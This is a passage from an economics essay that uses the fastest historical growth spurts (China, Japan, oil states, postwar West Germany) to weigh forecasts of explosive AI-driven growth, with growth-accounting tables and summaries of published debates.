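# What the fastest historical growth spurts imply about ceilings on AI-driven growth

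## How growth is measured and what a ceiling would mean

Economic growth is the rise in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for more than a century. Some poorer countries, notably in East Asia, have grown several times faster for a decade or longer. Economists call this catch-up growth, because it comes from adopting methods and machines that richer economies already use. Even so, no large economy has grown much faster than 10 per cent a year for ten years.

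Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth fall on both sides of that mark. Economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gave a median forecast for the United States of 2.5 per cent a year, or 3.5 per cent if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economist Anton Korinek has modelled productivity growth above 18 per cent a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder calculates that output could double in about a year under full automation, where machines can do every task, including making more machines.

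A growth spurt is a period in which an economy grows much faster than both its own earlier trend and the richest economies. Past spurts are the closest thing to direct evidence of how fast a whole economy can grow, and people on both sides of the debate over AI-driven growth cite them.

### Real output and doubling times

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines as the value of the final goods and services that the country produces. That value can rise simply because prices do. In an example from the St. Louis Fed's *What Is GDP, and Why Is It Important?*, GDP rises 10 per cent, from $20 trillion to $22 trillion, but prices rise 6 per cent, so the country produces only about 4 per cent more. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes, and economists who talk about growth nearly always mean growth in real GDP.

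Small differences in the growth rate compound. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the US economy would be 25 per cent larger by 2050 if it grew by 3.5 rather than 2.5 per cent a year. Large differences are easier to grasp as doubling times, the number of years an economy takes to double. An economy growing at an annual rate *g*, written as a decimal, doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage rate gives a good approximation.

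| Annual growth | Continuous rate (per year) | Doubling time | Output after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 35 years | 1.2 |
| 5% | 0.049 | 14 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 18% | 0.166 | 4.2 years | 5.2 |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 1,024 |

The second column is there because some writers on AI use continuous rates. An annual rate compares output with output twelve months before. A continuous rate describes the pace at an instant and assumes that growth compounds continuously. The formula 1 + *g* = *e*^*r* links the annual rate *g* to the continuous rate *r*. The two are nearly equal at 2 per cent but diverge at high rates. Binder, for instance, writes of an economy growing at 0.8 per year and doubling in ten months. That is a continuous rate, equivalent to annual growth of about 123 per cent. Misreading it as 80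 per cent a year would give a doubling time of fourteen months.

Official statistics can mislead in a different way. The BEA (2019) expresses quarterly changes at annual rates so that periods of different lengths can be compared. When an economy rebounds by 7 per cent in one quarter, the news therefore reports growth of 31 per cent, though nobody expects the economy to repeat that rebound in each of the next three quarters.

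### Splitting growth into its sources

Growth accounting is the standard way to ask where growth came from:

output growth = capital share × capital growth + labour share × labour growth + TFP growth

Capital here means machines, buildings and infrastructure. The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers, usually about a third and two thirds. Under textbook assumptions about competition, they also measure how strongly output responds to a small increase in each input. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of capital and labour combined. Economists can't observe it directly, so they estimate TFP growth as the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't explain.

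In a textbook table from Macmillan, an economy grows at 3 per cent. Capital grows at 3 per cent and has a share of 0.33, so it contributes 0.99 percentage points. Labour grows at 1 per cent and has a share of 0.67, so it contributes 0.67 points. The remaining 1.34 points, a little under half of the total, are attributed to total factor productivity (TFP).

If the same country goes on an investment drive and expands its capital by 12 per cent a year, capital's contribution rises to about 4 points and output growth to about 6 per cent. Quadrupling capital growth only doubles output growth, and even that overstates the effect, because the calculation holds capital's share fixed. Output lags because capital has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. To reach 10 per cent, the country would need still faster investment, many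 more workers or a jump in TFP. AI could change the calculation most through the labour term, because a human workforce grows by a few per cent a year at best, whereas the number of machines that do workers' jobs can grow as fast as people build them.

The identity doesn't show what causes growth. New methods often come built into new machines, so the split between capital and TFP is partly a matter of convention. When a farmhand takes a factory job, the number of workers stays the same, so if labour is measured by a simple head count, the gain in output is counted as TFP. Still, capital and labour fairly clearly account for only part of the growth in rich countries. CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale* applies the method to the decades after 1960 and attributes less than half of US growth to them. An economy at the frontier, one that already uses the most productive known methods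 and so has no leader to copy, depends heavily on new ideas for growth.

### Faster growth or a one-time climb

Fast growth can mean that an economy's growth rate has risen permanently, which economists call a growth effect. It can also be a level effect, in which output rises to a higher level and growth then returns to its earlier rate. Until output reaches that level, the annual figures may look identical in both cases.

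Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the distinction to argue that AI could bring a burst of very fast growth without changing the long-run rate. The speed of that burst depends on how long the gain takes to arrive. A one-time tenfold gain in productivity would mean growth of 26 per cent a year if it took ten years. Over thirty years it would mean 8 per cent, which East Asia has matched, and over a century 2.3 per cent, which would hardly stand out. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays could spread the gain out like this.

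Catch-up growth is a level effect spread over many years. As a country approaches the leaders' output per worker, it has less left to copy. Recovery growth, which returns an economy to its level of output before a war or collapse, is an even clearer case. If output halves and then doubles over the next three years, growth in those three years averages 26 per cent a year, but output only returns to its original level.

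*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. This threshold, which most of the literature has adopted, is about ten times the present pace. Erdil and Besiroglu also use 30 per cent but measure it against the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Under their definition, a single year of such growth would be enough.

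Rapid growth is much harder to believe the longer it is supposed to last. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, notes that growth of 30 per cent a year for a century would multiply income some 250 billion times. He thinks 30 per cent growth is very unlikely, but more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a sustained run.

Jones and Davidson were also talking about different economies. Davidson had suggested that AI might let everyone on Earth consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year. That would raise world output per person a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30 per cent annual growth. Jones replied that this is mostly convergence to living standards that already exist, and that someone would have to explain how AI would fix the corruption, weak property rights and conflict that keep poor countries poor. His objection is fair,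 because world output could in principle grow quickly while the frontier moved rather little. Evidence about world growth is therefore not enough to show what would happen in rich countries.

### The highest rate seen and the highest rate possible

A growth ceiling is a rate that an economy cannot exceed because some input or process cannot expand faster. The highest growth rate on record shows only that the ceiling in that country at that time was at least that high. To show that the record rate was the ceiling, one has to identify the input or process that limited growth and show that more of everything else would not have made growth faster.

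Erdil and Besiroglu describe one possible ceiling. In the growth theory they favour, new ideas drive long-run growth, people produce the ideas, and ideas become harder to find. Growth at the technological frontier therefore cannot stay far above population growth, which limits it to about 3 per cent a year. This qualifies as a ceiling because the theory gives a mechanism for it, and it fits the long record of steady growth in frontier economies. The limit does not apply to countries that are copying existing ideas, because they need few new ones, which is how South Korea or China could grow at several times that rate. It would also no longer apply if machines could do the research.

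Binder's doubling time comes from a different kind of ceiling, the capital reproduction rate. This is the fastest rate at which an economy's machines could make more machines if people reinvested all output. No country has come near it, because a shortage of workers or ideas, or people's wish to consume, has always slowed growth first.

Davidson considers the objection that 30 per cent annual growth is too far outside experience to take seriously, and replies that the same reasoning has failed before. By his figures, world growth had never exceeded 0.3 per cent a year by 1750, so an economist of the time could have ruled out the 3 per cent that came later. Jones is not persuaded by this comparison of tenfold increases. If growth in the distant past was close to zero, the ratio of later to earlier growth can be as large as one likes, so the same argument could justify almost any growth rate.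 He thinks history supports a rise of about three percentage points. Davidson accepts that the ratio is sensitive to the starting rate, but adds that one could use only rates that societies sustained through several doublings.

Jones seems right that a pattern in ratios is weak evidence for any particular number. But Davidson's narrower point still holds. People have broken the growth record by a wide margin before, so the current record cannot rule out a higher rate unless someone also explains what would prevent it.

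### The argument from past growth spurts

The case for expecting modest growth from AI, so far as it rests on history, has four steps:

1. No large economy has sustained much more than 10 per cent a year for a decade.
2. The fastest growers had advantages that a frontier economy lacks: methods to copy, underused workers, very high saving and determined governments.
3. The limits that held them there will still hold when AI does much of the work.
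4. So AI-driven growth in rich economies will not go much higher.

Premise 1 concerns the historical record, and its wording excludes small economies, single boom years and most rebounds from war. Sceptics rely on it together with premise 2. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls a world economy that doubles every two or three years unprecedented "even for developing countries undergoing rapid catch-up growth". The word "even" implies that if countries with everything in their favour grew at 10 per cent, a country without those advantages should grow more slowly.

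That inference works only if AI brings no comparable advantage, and AI might bring one. A country with millions of underused farm workers can expand its industrial workforce quickly for a while, and so can a country whose machines do the work of people. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which growth statistics alone cannot establish. Whether that premise holds depends on what ran out in each spurt. Perhaps a country ran short of workers to move, investments worth making, or time to learn new methods, or its voters and governments would no longer tolerate the upheaval. AI might end a shortage of workers without making the upheaval any easier to accept politically.

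The same history can also support the opposite reading. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI that can do most or all human work would bring growth of at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy, an economist, took this to mean growth of about 20 per cent a year per person, or some 90 years of ordinary progress in ten. Besiroglu, who also co-wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argued that double-digit growth has happened many times, including in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. He said these precedents rule out starting from a very low probability, so the possibility of 20 per cent growth should be judged on its merits. He did not claim that East Asia shows what AI will do.

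Clancy accepted the precedents and some chance of a repeat, but replied that people do not typically believe any of these accelerations came from "a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy". That makes the spurts a weaker precedent for AI-driven growth. Clancy does not draw this conclusion, but it also makes them weaker evidence for a ceiling, since if abundant intelligence did not drive any of the spurts, they cannot show how fast an economy could grow with it.

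His stronger evidence is from the technological frontier, where US growth stayed at around 2 per cent a year even as electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed the material world. Clancy explained this with a simple model. Each year, machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks of invention, which frees 1 per cent of the inventors to help with the rest, but invention also becomes 1 per cent harder. The two effects cancel, so growth stays steady. It accelerates sharply only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

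Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely needs one or the other, and he expected that requirement to be met because investment can expand computing power far faster than any human workforce can grow. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks", such as licences, clinical trials, scarce materials and crops that take a season to grow. If AI of the kind they were discussing were developed, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 per cent. By the end, Besiroglu said that anything between 25 and 75 per cent struck a reasonable balance.

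## The fastest growth on record

China has come about as close as any country to disproving premise 1, that no large economy has sustained growth of much more than 10 per cent a year for a decade. Its output per person grew by 10.1 per cent a year between 2001 and 2011, according to the World Bank figures in *Constant GDP per capita for China* on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's online database. Total output grew slightly faster, because the population was growing by about half a per cent a year.

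The Penn World Table, which economists use to compare countries, replaces China's official growth rates with lower ones. In FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China*, which comes from that source, total output grew by 8.9 per cent a year over the same decade. If the lower figure is right, the record probably belongs to Japan. Output per person there grew by 9.3 per cent a year from 1960 to 1969, according to the World Bank figures in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Japan*, and total output grew by a little over 10 per cent a year. The premise is true in either case, but only because it is worded as "much more than 10 per cent".

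The table below compares China with the world and with Equatorial Guinea, a Central African country that had fewer than a million people when its oil boom began in the 1990s. The world figures combine two FRED series, *Constant GDP per capita for the World* and *Population Growth for World*. Equatorial Guinea's growth per person comes from FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Equatorial Guinea*, and its total growth comes from Macrotrends' *Equatorial Guinea GDP Growth Rate 1981-2025*. China's growth per person is higher than its total growth because the per-person figure comes from the World Bank and the total from the Penn World Table.

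| Length of spell | Economy | Fastest total growth (per year) | Fastest growth per person (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | Equatorial Guinea | 150% (1997) | 140% (1997) |
| | China | 13.8% (1970) | 16.1% (1970) |
| | World | 6.6% (1964) | 4.4% (1964) |
| Five years | Equatorial Guinea | 50% (1994–99) | 44% (1994–99) |
| | China | 9.5% (2002–07) | 11.2% (1991–96) |
| | World | 5.6% (1961–66) | 3.5% (1961–66) |
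| Ten years | Equatorial Guinea | 39% (1994–2004) | 33% (1994–2004) |
| | China | 8.9% (2001–11) | 10.1% (2001–11) |
| | World | 5.3% (1963–73) | 3.2% (1963–73) |
| 25 years | Equatorial Guinea | at least 18% (1991–2016) | 14.6% (1984–2009) |
| | China | 7.3% (1990–2015) | 9.2% (1982–2007) |
| | World | 4.1% (1960–85) | 2.1% (1960–85) |

These figures leave out China's recovery from the famine of 1959–61, the world's rebound from the pandemic in 2021, and war economies such as the United States, which grew by about 18 per cent a year in 1941–43. Even so, some of the growth in China's best year was recovery. Output per person fell in 1967 and 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, and in 1970 was only 13 per cent above its 1966 level.

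The highest recorded growth rate falls as the period gets longer and as the economy gets larger. Much of this is arithmetic, and the pattern would appear even if no economy had ever come near a ceiling. A ten-year average can't exceed the best single year within it. World growth is a weighted average of national growth rates, so the world can't grow faster than its fastest-growing country. A large country's growth rate is likewise an average across its regions. Shenzhen, for example, grew far faster than China as a whole.

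Arithmetic alone doesn't determine how steeply the maximum falls over longer periods, though. Growth per person in Equatorial Guinea drops from 140 per cent in the best year to under 15 per cent over the best 25 years, as one would expect from a single large gain. China's drops only from 16 to 9 per cent, because whatever was driving growth there continued for a generation.

Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30 per cent a year, refers to world output, so the world figures matter most. Since 1960, when the World Bank's series begins, world output has never grown by as much as 7 per cent in a year. In its best decade it grew by an average of 5.3 per cent a year, a rate that would double it in about 13 years, and population growth supplied about two of those percentage points. Output grew by 6.4 per cent in the rebound of 2021, but output per person that year was only 1.5 per cent higher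 than in 2019.

### Oil booms, rebounds and casinos

Equatorial Guinea's total output grew by 39 per cent a year for a decade, above the 30 per cent threshold. Premise 1 is therefore true only of large economies. Whether that restriction is fair depends on why small economies can grow so fast.

In *Learning from Double-Digit Growth Experiences*, Werker (2012) searched World Bank data for countries whose total output grew by at least 10 per cent a year over eight years or more between 1960 and 2010. He found 33 such spells, compared with 148 in which growth averaged 6 to 7 per cent, and no country had more than one. Natural resource exports helped drive 17 of the 33, and recovery from conflict helped drive nine, with some spells involving both. Without the resource exporters and the post-war recoveries, the only populous countries left on the list are Japan, Brazil from 1966 to 1975, and China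 from 1977 to 2010.

Oil can transform a small economy because foreign companies bring the rigs, the money and the engineers, and the world market buys the oil. As Werker points out, GDP automatically rises by the market value of whatever a country extracts. Output per person in Equatorial Guinea rose seventeenfold between 1994 and 2004. It peaked in 2008 and had fallen by 61 per cent by 2024. Guyana, which also has fewer than a million people, has had a similar boom in the 2020s.

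The effect is weaker in larger economies and almost disappears in the largest. Azerbaijan, with more than eight million people, grew by 26, 35 and 25 per cent in 2005, 2006 and 2007, according to a copy of the World Bank's growth table that bumbeishvili posted on GitHub. The United States' annual output is worth roughly ten times all the oil the world produces in a year, so no oil discovery could double it.

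Rebounds can be just as fast. Bosnia and Herzegovina grew by 89 per cent in 1996, the year after its war ended. Its output nearly quadrupled between 1994 and 1999, an average growth rate of 31 per cent a year, and growth then slowed to 5.5 per cent in 2000. Libya's surge in 2012 was also a rebound. The civil war of 2011 had halted most of its oil exports, but the wells were still there when the fighting stopped. A large economy could grow like this too, but only after losing much of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu's measure compares output with its previous peak, so it would exclude most of this growth. West Germany and Japan are harder to dismiss as rebounds, because both kept growing quickly after regaining their pre-war output.

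Macao, a Chinese territory of about half a million people, grew by an average of at least 10 per cent a year from 1999 to 2009. Werker attributes this growth to tourism and gambling. Casinos are illegal in mainland China, so Macao could offer casino gambling to more than a billion people who could not get it at home. No large economy has a neighbour big enough, relative to itself, to provide a similar source of growth.

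Oil exporters and casino towns depended on a world economy thousands of times their size for equipment and customers. A rich country that bought its AI hardware abroad might have a weaker version of this advantage. The world as a whole would have to build the hardware itself, so it is fair to set these cases aside when asking how fast world output could grow.

### How often growth takes off and how long it lasts

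In its *Growth Report* (2008), the Commission on Growth and Development, an international panel backed by the World Bank and several governments, identified 13 economies that had grown by at least 7 per cent a year for 25 years or longer since 1950. At that pace, output almost doubles every decade. The 13 were Botswana, Brazil, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Malta, Oman, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand. The commission found that all of them made good use of the world economy, kept their economies stable, saved and invested heavily, let markets allocate resources and had capable governments.

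Bretton Woods Project's *Everything old is new again* (2008), a critique from a group that monitors the World Bank, noted that the commission chose to study only these 13. This weakens the list of shared features, since countries that stagnated may have had many of them too. The selection doesn't affect the growth rates themselves, which show how rarely such fast growth lasts. On the Penn World Table's cautious figures, even China's best 25 years only just pass the test.

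Many growth spurts begin, but far fewer last. Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004) in *Growth Accelerations* counted an acceleration when growth in output per person rose by at least two percentage points, was at least 3.5 per cent over eight years, and took output above its earlier peak. The last condition ruled out pure recoveries. They found 83 accelerations in 110 countries between 1957 and 1992, so a typical country had about a one-in-four chance of starting one in a given decade. On average, growth rose by 4.7 percentage points. The United States, a frontier economy, appears once, in 1961, when its growth per person rose from 0.9 to 3.9 per cent.

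Hausmann and his co-authors also examined conditions around the start of each acceleration. Compared with the previous seven years, investment as a share of output was typically 16 per cent higher, the export share was 11 per cent higher, and the currency was about 22 per cent cheaper after allowing for inflation. A change of political regime raised the chance of an acceleration by about five percentage points, and the effect was larger for moves towards autocracy than towards democracy. A large improvement in export prices relative to import prices added about four points. Economic reform made no statistically significant difference in the main estimates.

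Together, these factors predicted accelerations poorly. For the accelerations that did occur, the model's average predicted probability was only 10 per cent. Economists who can't explain the timing of past spurts should be cautious about saying what AI would need to start one. Many accelerations also didn't last. Of the 69 that Hausmann and colleagues could follow for longer, 37 led to another decade or so of growth at 2 per cent or more, 16 to slower growth and 16 to decline.

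The very highest growth rates in their data deserve suspicion, because searching many countries for the largest number tends to turn up the largest errors as well. The fastest growth in their list is Haiti's, at 12.7 per cent a year per person from 1990, a figure from the Penn World Table. In the World Bank's data, Haiti's output per person shrank by 5 per cent a year over the same period.

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, identified 28 spells in which output per person grew by more than 6 per cent a year. The median spell lasted nine years, although their method could not detect spells shorter than eight. Median growth afterwards was 2.1 per cent, close to the world average. In their data, China had grown this fast for 33 years, and only Taiwan (32 years) and South Korea (29) came close. The fastest spell was Trinidad and Tobago's, which averaged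 9.8 per cent, followed by those of Gabon and Angola, both oil exporters.

Across countries, growth in one decade only weakly predicted growth in the next, with a correlation of 0.24 to 0.36. This is regression to the mean, in which more ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones. Pritchett and Summers argued that forecasters should therefore expect fast growth to fade unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise.

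China has since provided a test. Its output per person grew by 9.7 per cent a year in the 2000s, and one of their regressions predicted 5.0 per cent a year from 2013 to 2023. The actual rate was 5.7 per cent, according to World Bank figures. That is a good result for such a simple method, though other forecasters also predicted the slowdown. The International Monetary Fund expected about 6.5 per cent a year for 2014–18, which was almost exactly right.

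Regression to the mean is a strong argument against extrapolating a boom, but a weaker one against a forecast that gives a cause for faster growth. Countries tend to fall back to growth of about 2 per cent, roughly the long-run pace of the frontier, and a technology that changed the frontier's pace would change that average too. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay forecasts a similar effect from AI, with a temporary and possibly dramatic acceleration followed by steady growth at a higher rate than today's. Its author still struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 per cent.

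### A record from one technological era

A record also depends on the cases available. Pritchett and Summers put average growth per person at 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and their data cover about 740 country-decades. If those were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would average about 8.4 per cent. Ten times as many draws would raise the expected record only to about 9.6 per cent. Real growth rates have more extreme values than a bell curve, so ordinary variation among countries can roughly account for a record near 10 per cent, even if no ceiling stopped the fastest country.

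On the same assumptions, 30 per cent lies 14 standard deviations above the average, so neither luck nor good policy would produce it from that distribution. Explosive growth would require a change in the distribution itself. More examples from the same era can't show whether such a change is possible, because people did or supervised nearly all the work in all those decades.

Evidence from other eras is much rougher. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output, which go back to prehistory and rely on crude guesses about early incomes. In these data, growth rates differ by five orders of magnitude and tend to rise as the world economy gets larger. AI Impacts found that each time world output doubled, the amount added each year roughly tripled. Under steady exponential growth, that amount would only double.

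In a simple version of this pattern, the annual increase in output is proportional to output raised to the power 1.5. The growth rate is then proportional to the square root of output, so it doubles whenever output quadruples. If growth starts at 1 per cent a year, output becomes infinite after 1 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 200 years. Infinite output is impossible. AI Impacts doesn't take the date seriously, but treats the result as a sign that large increases in growth are consistent with history.

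Growth also fell far behind this pattern during the twentieth century, and it has slowed over the past half-century. AI Impacts suggests population may be the reason. If growth used to speed up because a richer world supported more people, it would stop speeding up once richer people began to have fewer children. AI Impacts notes that growth might speed up again if machines could do people's work.

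## Recovery from war in West Germany and Japan

Output in what became West Germany grew by about 20 per cent a year between 1946 and 1950, but this only returned it to its 1938 level. This was recovery growth, whereas catch-up growth takes an economy beyond any level it has reached before. West Germany and Japan had both kinds after the Second World War, and the two partly overlapped. If most of their fast growth after they regained their prewar output was still recovery, the two countries are poor evidence of how fast an undamaged economy can grow.

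### Output, capital and labour from 1938 to 1973

*Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) estimates West German output, capital and labour before, during and after the war. The first four columns of figures below give growth rates in per cent a year, and the last two give levels calculated by compounding those rates. The wartime figures are rough. Labour is measured by population until 1950 and by hours worked after that.

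| Period | Output | Capital | Labour | TFP | Output at end (1938 = 100) | Capital at end (1938 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938–44 | 3.7 | 2.9 | −2.3 | 4.3 | 124 | 119 |
| 1944–46 | −37.6 | −8.8 | 9.8 | −41.2 | 48 | 99 |
| 1946–50 | 19.9 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 18.1 | 100 | 103 |
| 1950–60 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 215 | 179 |
| 1960–73 | 3.5 | 6.5 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 334 | 406 |

The output figure for 1960–73 looks low. Eichengreen and Ritschl's own comparison of German and British productivity implies growth of about 4 per cent a year.

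Japan's data for the late 1940s are poorer, but the outline is similar. Gilchrist and Williams (2004), in *Transition Dynamics in Vintage Capital Models*, put each country's loss of capital through destruction and dismantling at 20 to 25 per cent. About 8 million people returned to Japan after the war, adding a tenth to its population. The economist Lawrence Christiano estimated that Japanese output in 1946 was 47 per cent below its pre-war trend. Industrial production regained its pre-war peak in 1950 in West Germany and in 1954 in Japan. West German growth roughly halved after 1960, while Japan grew by about 10 per cent a year through the 1960s.

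### How a few repairs restarted idle factories

West German output fell by about 60 per cent between 1944 and 1946, but industrial capital fell by only 15 per cent. Firms had invested so heavily during the war that in 1946 they still had more plant than in 1936. But they lacked coal. Coal output fell by 57 per cent over the same two years, and the railways struggled to deliver what was mined.

Allied air forces had aimed for this result. From mid-1944, as Eichengreen and Ritschl describe, they concentrated on power stations, synthetic fuel plants and railways. If factories need coal in fixed proportion to their output and receive 40 per cent of the usual amount, they can produce at most 40 per cent of their usual output, however many machines they own. The same arithmetic makes recovery fast. Repairing a bridge lets trains carry coal to a power station that supplies a whole district, and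 factories that cost many times as much as the bridge start up again.

Recovery requires people who still know how to run the factories. West Germany kept most of its engineers and skilled workers despite terrible casualties, and its firms kept their designs and their knowledge of suppliers and customers. The managers who had organised the war economy also went on to run big business in the 1950s, apart from a few of the most compromised collaborators with the Nazi regime.

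TFP accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points of annual growth in 1946–50, but very little of that came from new methods. Growth accounting counts a factory as capital even when it is idle, so when the factory restarts, the extra output appears as higher productivity.

### The currency reform and the refugees

World Finance's *The German economic miracle, then and now* gives the conventional account, which credits West Germany's revival to the 1948 currency reform and American aid under the Marshall Plan. Before the reform, the authorities held prices down while far too much money circulated. A firm that sold its goods at the legal price received money that bought very little, so it had good reason to hoard or barter them instead. In June 1948 the western occupation zones replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark and cancelled most of the old money. At the same time, Ludwig Erhard,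 who ran the zones' economic administration, lifted many price controls, and firms again had good reason to sell their goods for money.

Growth sped up after the reform, from about 15 per cent a year between 1946 and 1948 to about 25 per cent a year over the next two years. Some of that acceleration may not be real, since statisticians can easily miss hoarded and bartered goods. The recovery had also started before the reform, with coal output rising by a third in 1947. And the reform left many controls in place. Eichengreen and Ritschl point out that the government kept coal, electricity and rail prices below cost and held down rents. Vonyó, an economic historian whose 2018 book covers the same period, likewise describes regulated markets and extensive state intervention.

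The Marshall Plan's money mattered less than its conditions, according to a survey of the research on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their work. Governments that accepted the aid had to liberalise trade and lift wartime controls. The aid also helped countries import raw materials and invest in industries that were bottlenecks for the rest of the economy.

All of this helped people use the capacity they had, but 44 per cent of West Germany's industrial machinery still stood idle in late 1948. One reason was that the workers were in the wrong places. About 10 million people moved to West Germany between 1945 and 1953, equal to a quarter of its 1945 population, many of them Germans whom eastern European governments had expelled. Bombing had destroyed much of the housing in the industrial cities, so a large share of the newcomers ended up in the countryside, where jobs were scarce.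 At the end of 1950, unemployment was 22 per cent in rural Schleswig-Holstein but below 5 per cent in industrial North Rhine-Westphalia.

*The bombing of Germany* (Vonyó 2012) found that this mismatch lasted until builders had replaced the urban housing. City factories ran below capacity because they lacked workers, while the rural economy gained labour. The refugees were therefore of limited use at first, but they later became a reserve of workers that industry could draw on for most of the 1950s, as national unemployment fell from 11 per cent in 1950 to 1.3 per cent in 1960.

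### Why fast growth outlasted the recovery

West German output passed its wartime peak in about 1953, so repairing war damage can't explain the further growth of about 70 per cent by 1960.

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued that recovery continues past the pre-war level of output, until output reaches the trend it would otherwise have followed. In his account, long-run output depends on the number of workers and their skills, which can keep growing even while war and depression hold production down. If the trend is 3 per cent a year and a country loses twelve years of growth, the trend is more than 40 per cent above the pre-war level when recovery begins.

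German output does seem to have behaved like this. Eichengreen and Ritschl extended Germany's 1900–13 trend forward and found that output per person stayed below it between the wars, came close in the early 1940s, collapsed, and then returned to it. They also compared 15 western European countries and found that those whose output fell furthest between 1941 and 1946 grew faster in the 1950s. Once they accounted for this, West Germany's growth was no longer unusual. Vonyó's *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008) similarly attributes most of the fast growth of the leading western economies in the 1950s and 1960s to reconstruction. However, fifteen countries is a small sample, and thirteen years of growth before 1914 are an unreliable guide to what Germany could have produced in 1960.

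The American economist Moses Abramovitz emphasised catch-up instead. Germany and Japan had been well behind the United States even before the war, with far less mass production. They also had the educated workers and institutions to adopt American methods. German output per worker fell from 46 per cent of the American level in 1938 to 30 per cent in 1950. Japan's relative position worsened about as much, and both countries regained their pre-war positions around 1960.

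By that yardstick, recovery accounts for all of West Germany's lead over the United States in productivity growth in the 1950s, and catch-up began only afterwards. But the distinction isn't clean, because American productivity had risen a great deal since 1938, and German firms had to use methods that were new to them to get back to 46 per cent of it. Japan after 1960 is a much clearer case. It had already regained its relative position and its growth didn't slow, so recovery can't be the main reason for that growth.

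Vonyó accepts that reconstruction lasted a long time but disagrees with Jánossy about the cause. Jánossy thought that war-damaged economies had too few machines for their workers, but West Germany had plenty. *The wartime origins of the Wirtschaftswunder* (Vonyó, 2014) argues that the productivity gap took a decade to close because the housing shortage kept workers away from the factories and the division of Germany cut western industry off from its eastern suppliers and customers. Industry therefore still had room to improve for years after the war.

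Eichengreen had earlier proposed a different explanation, a bargain in which unions limited their wage claims and employers invested the extra profits. A 1951 law gave workers' representatives seats on the boards of coal and steel companies, where they could check that employers kept their side of the bargain. The evidence he and Ritschl later assembled doesn't support such a bargain in the early years. Miners won pay rises of 9 and 10 per cent in 1950. Investment in coal and steel was so low that an energy crisis developed, and the government had to tax other industries to pay for new capacity. Wage restraint seems to have had an effect only from the mid-1950s, when growth was already fast, so it may have helped to prolong the boom but didn't start it.

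### What happens when an economy loses machines

In the standard growth model, which Robert Solow published in 1956, an economy that has lost machines but kept its workers earns a high return on each new machine because machines are scarce. Investment should jump at once and then decline as the shortage eases. If capital's share of income is a third and TFP grows at its normal pace, capital per worker should return to its long-run path about three times as fast as output per worker.

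In West Germany, capital per hour grew by 4.6 per cent a year in the 1950s. Output per hour grew by 6.9 per cent a year, which implies, under the model, that capital per hour should have grown by roughly 21 per cent a year.

King and Rebelo (1989), in *Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model*, showed how badly the model fails for Japan, where output per person in 1950 was 19 per cent of the American level. With a capital share of a third, output per worker varies with the cube root of capital per worker. If a shortage of capital were the only reason for the gap, Japan's capital per worker would have been 0.19³, or about 0.7 per cent, of the American level. The return on capital before depreciation varies with capital per worker raised to the power −2/3, so it would have been about 28 times the normal return. King and Rebelo took the normal return to be 16.5 per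 cent, made up of 6.5 per cent interest and 10 per cent depreciation. Multiplying by 28 and subtracting depreciation gives an interest rate of about 450 per cent a year, at which a machine would have paid for itself in under three months. Their own calculation put the rate at nearly 500 per cent.

Actual returns were high but far below that. Gilchrist and Williams report that shares in Japanese companies earned 28 per cent a year after inflation in the 1950s, against an average of 15 per cent in six other countries without such a boom. King and Rebelo added a cost to rapid investment, which lowered the interest rate but implied implausibly high valuations for existing factories.

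Much of the absurdity in the implied interest rate comes from using the United States as the target. Christiano measured Japan against its own pre-war trend instead and obtained a rate of about 40 per cent. The calculation with the American target therefore rules out the idea that Japan lacked only capital to be as productive as the United States, but Japan may still have been short of capital after the war.

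Gilchrist and Williams kept the capital shortage as an explanation and added old technology. The figures they use, in per cent a year, show the puzzle they set out to solve. The first row follows from the second and third.

| | West Germany, 1950–60 | West Germany, 1960–79 | Japan, 1950–60 | Japan, 1960–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 6.6 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Capital per worker | 4.5 | 6.7 | 1.5 | 10.4 |
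| Capital-output ratio | −2.1 | 2.1 | −4.0 | 3.4 |
| TFP | 4.8 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
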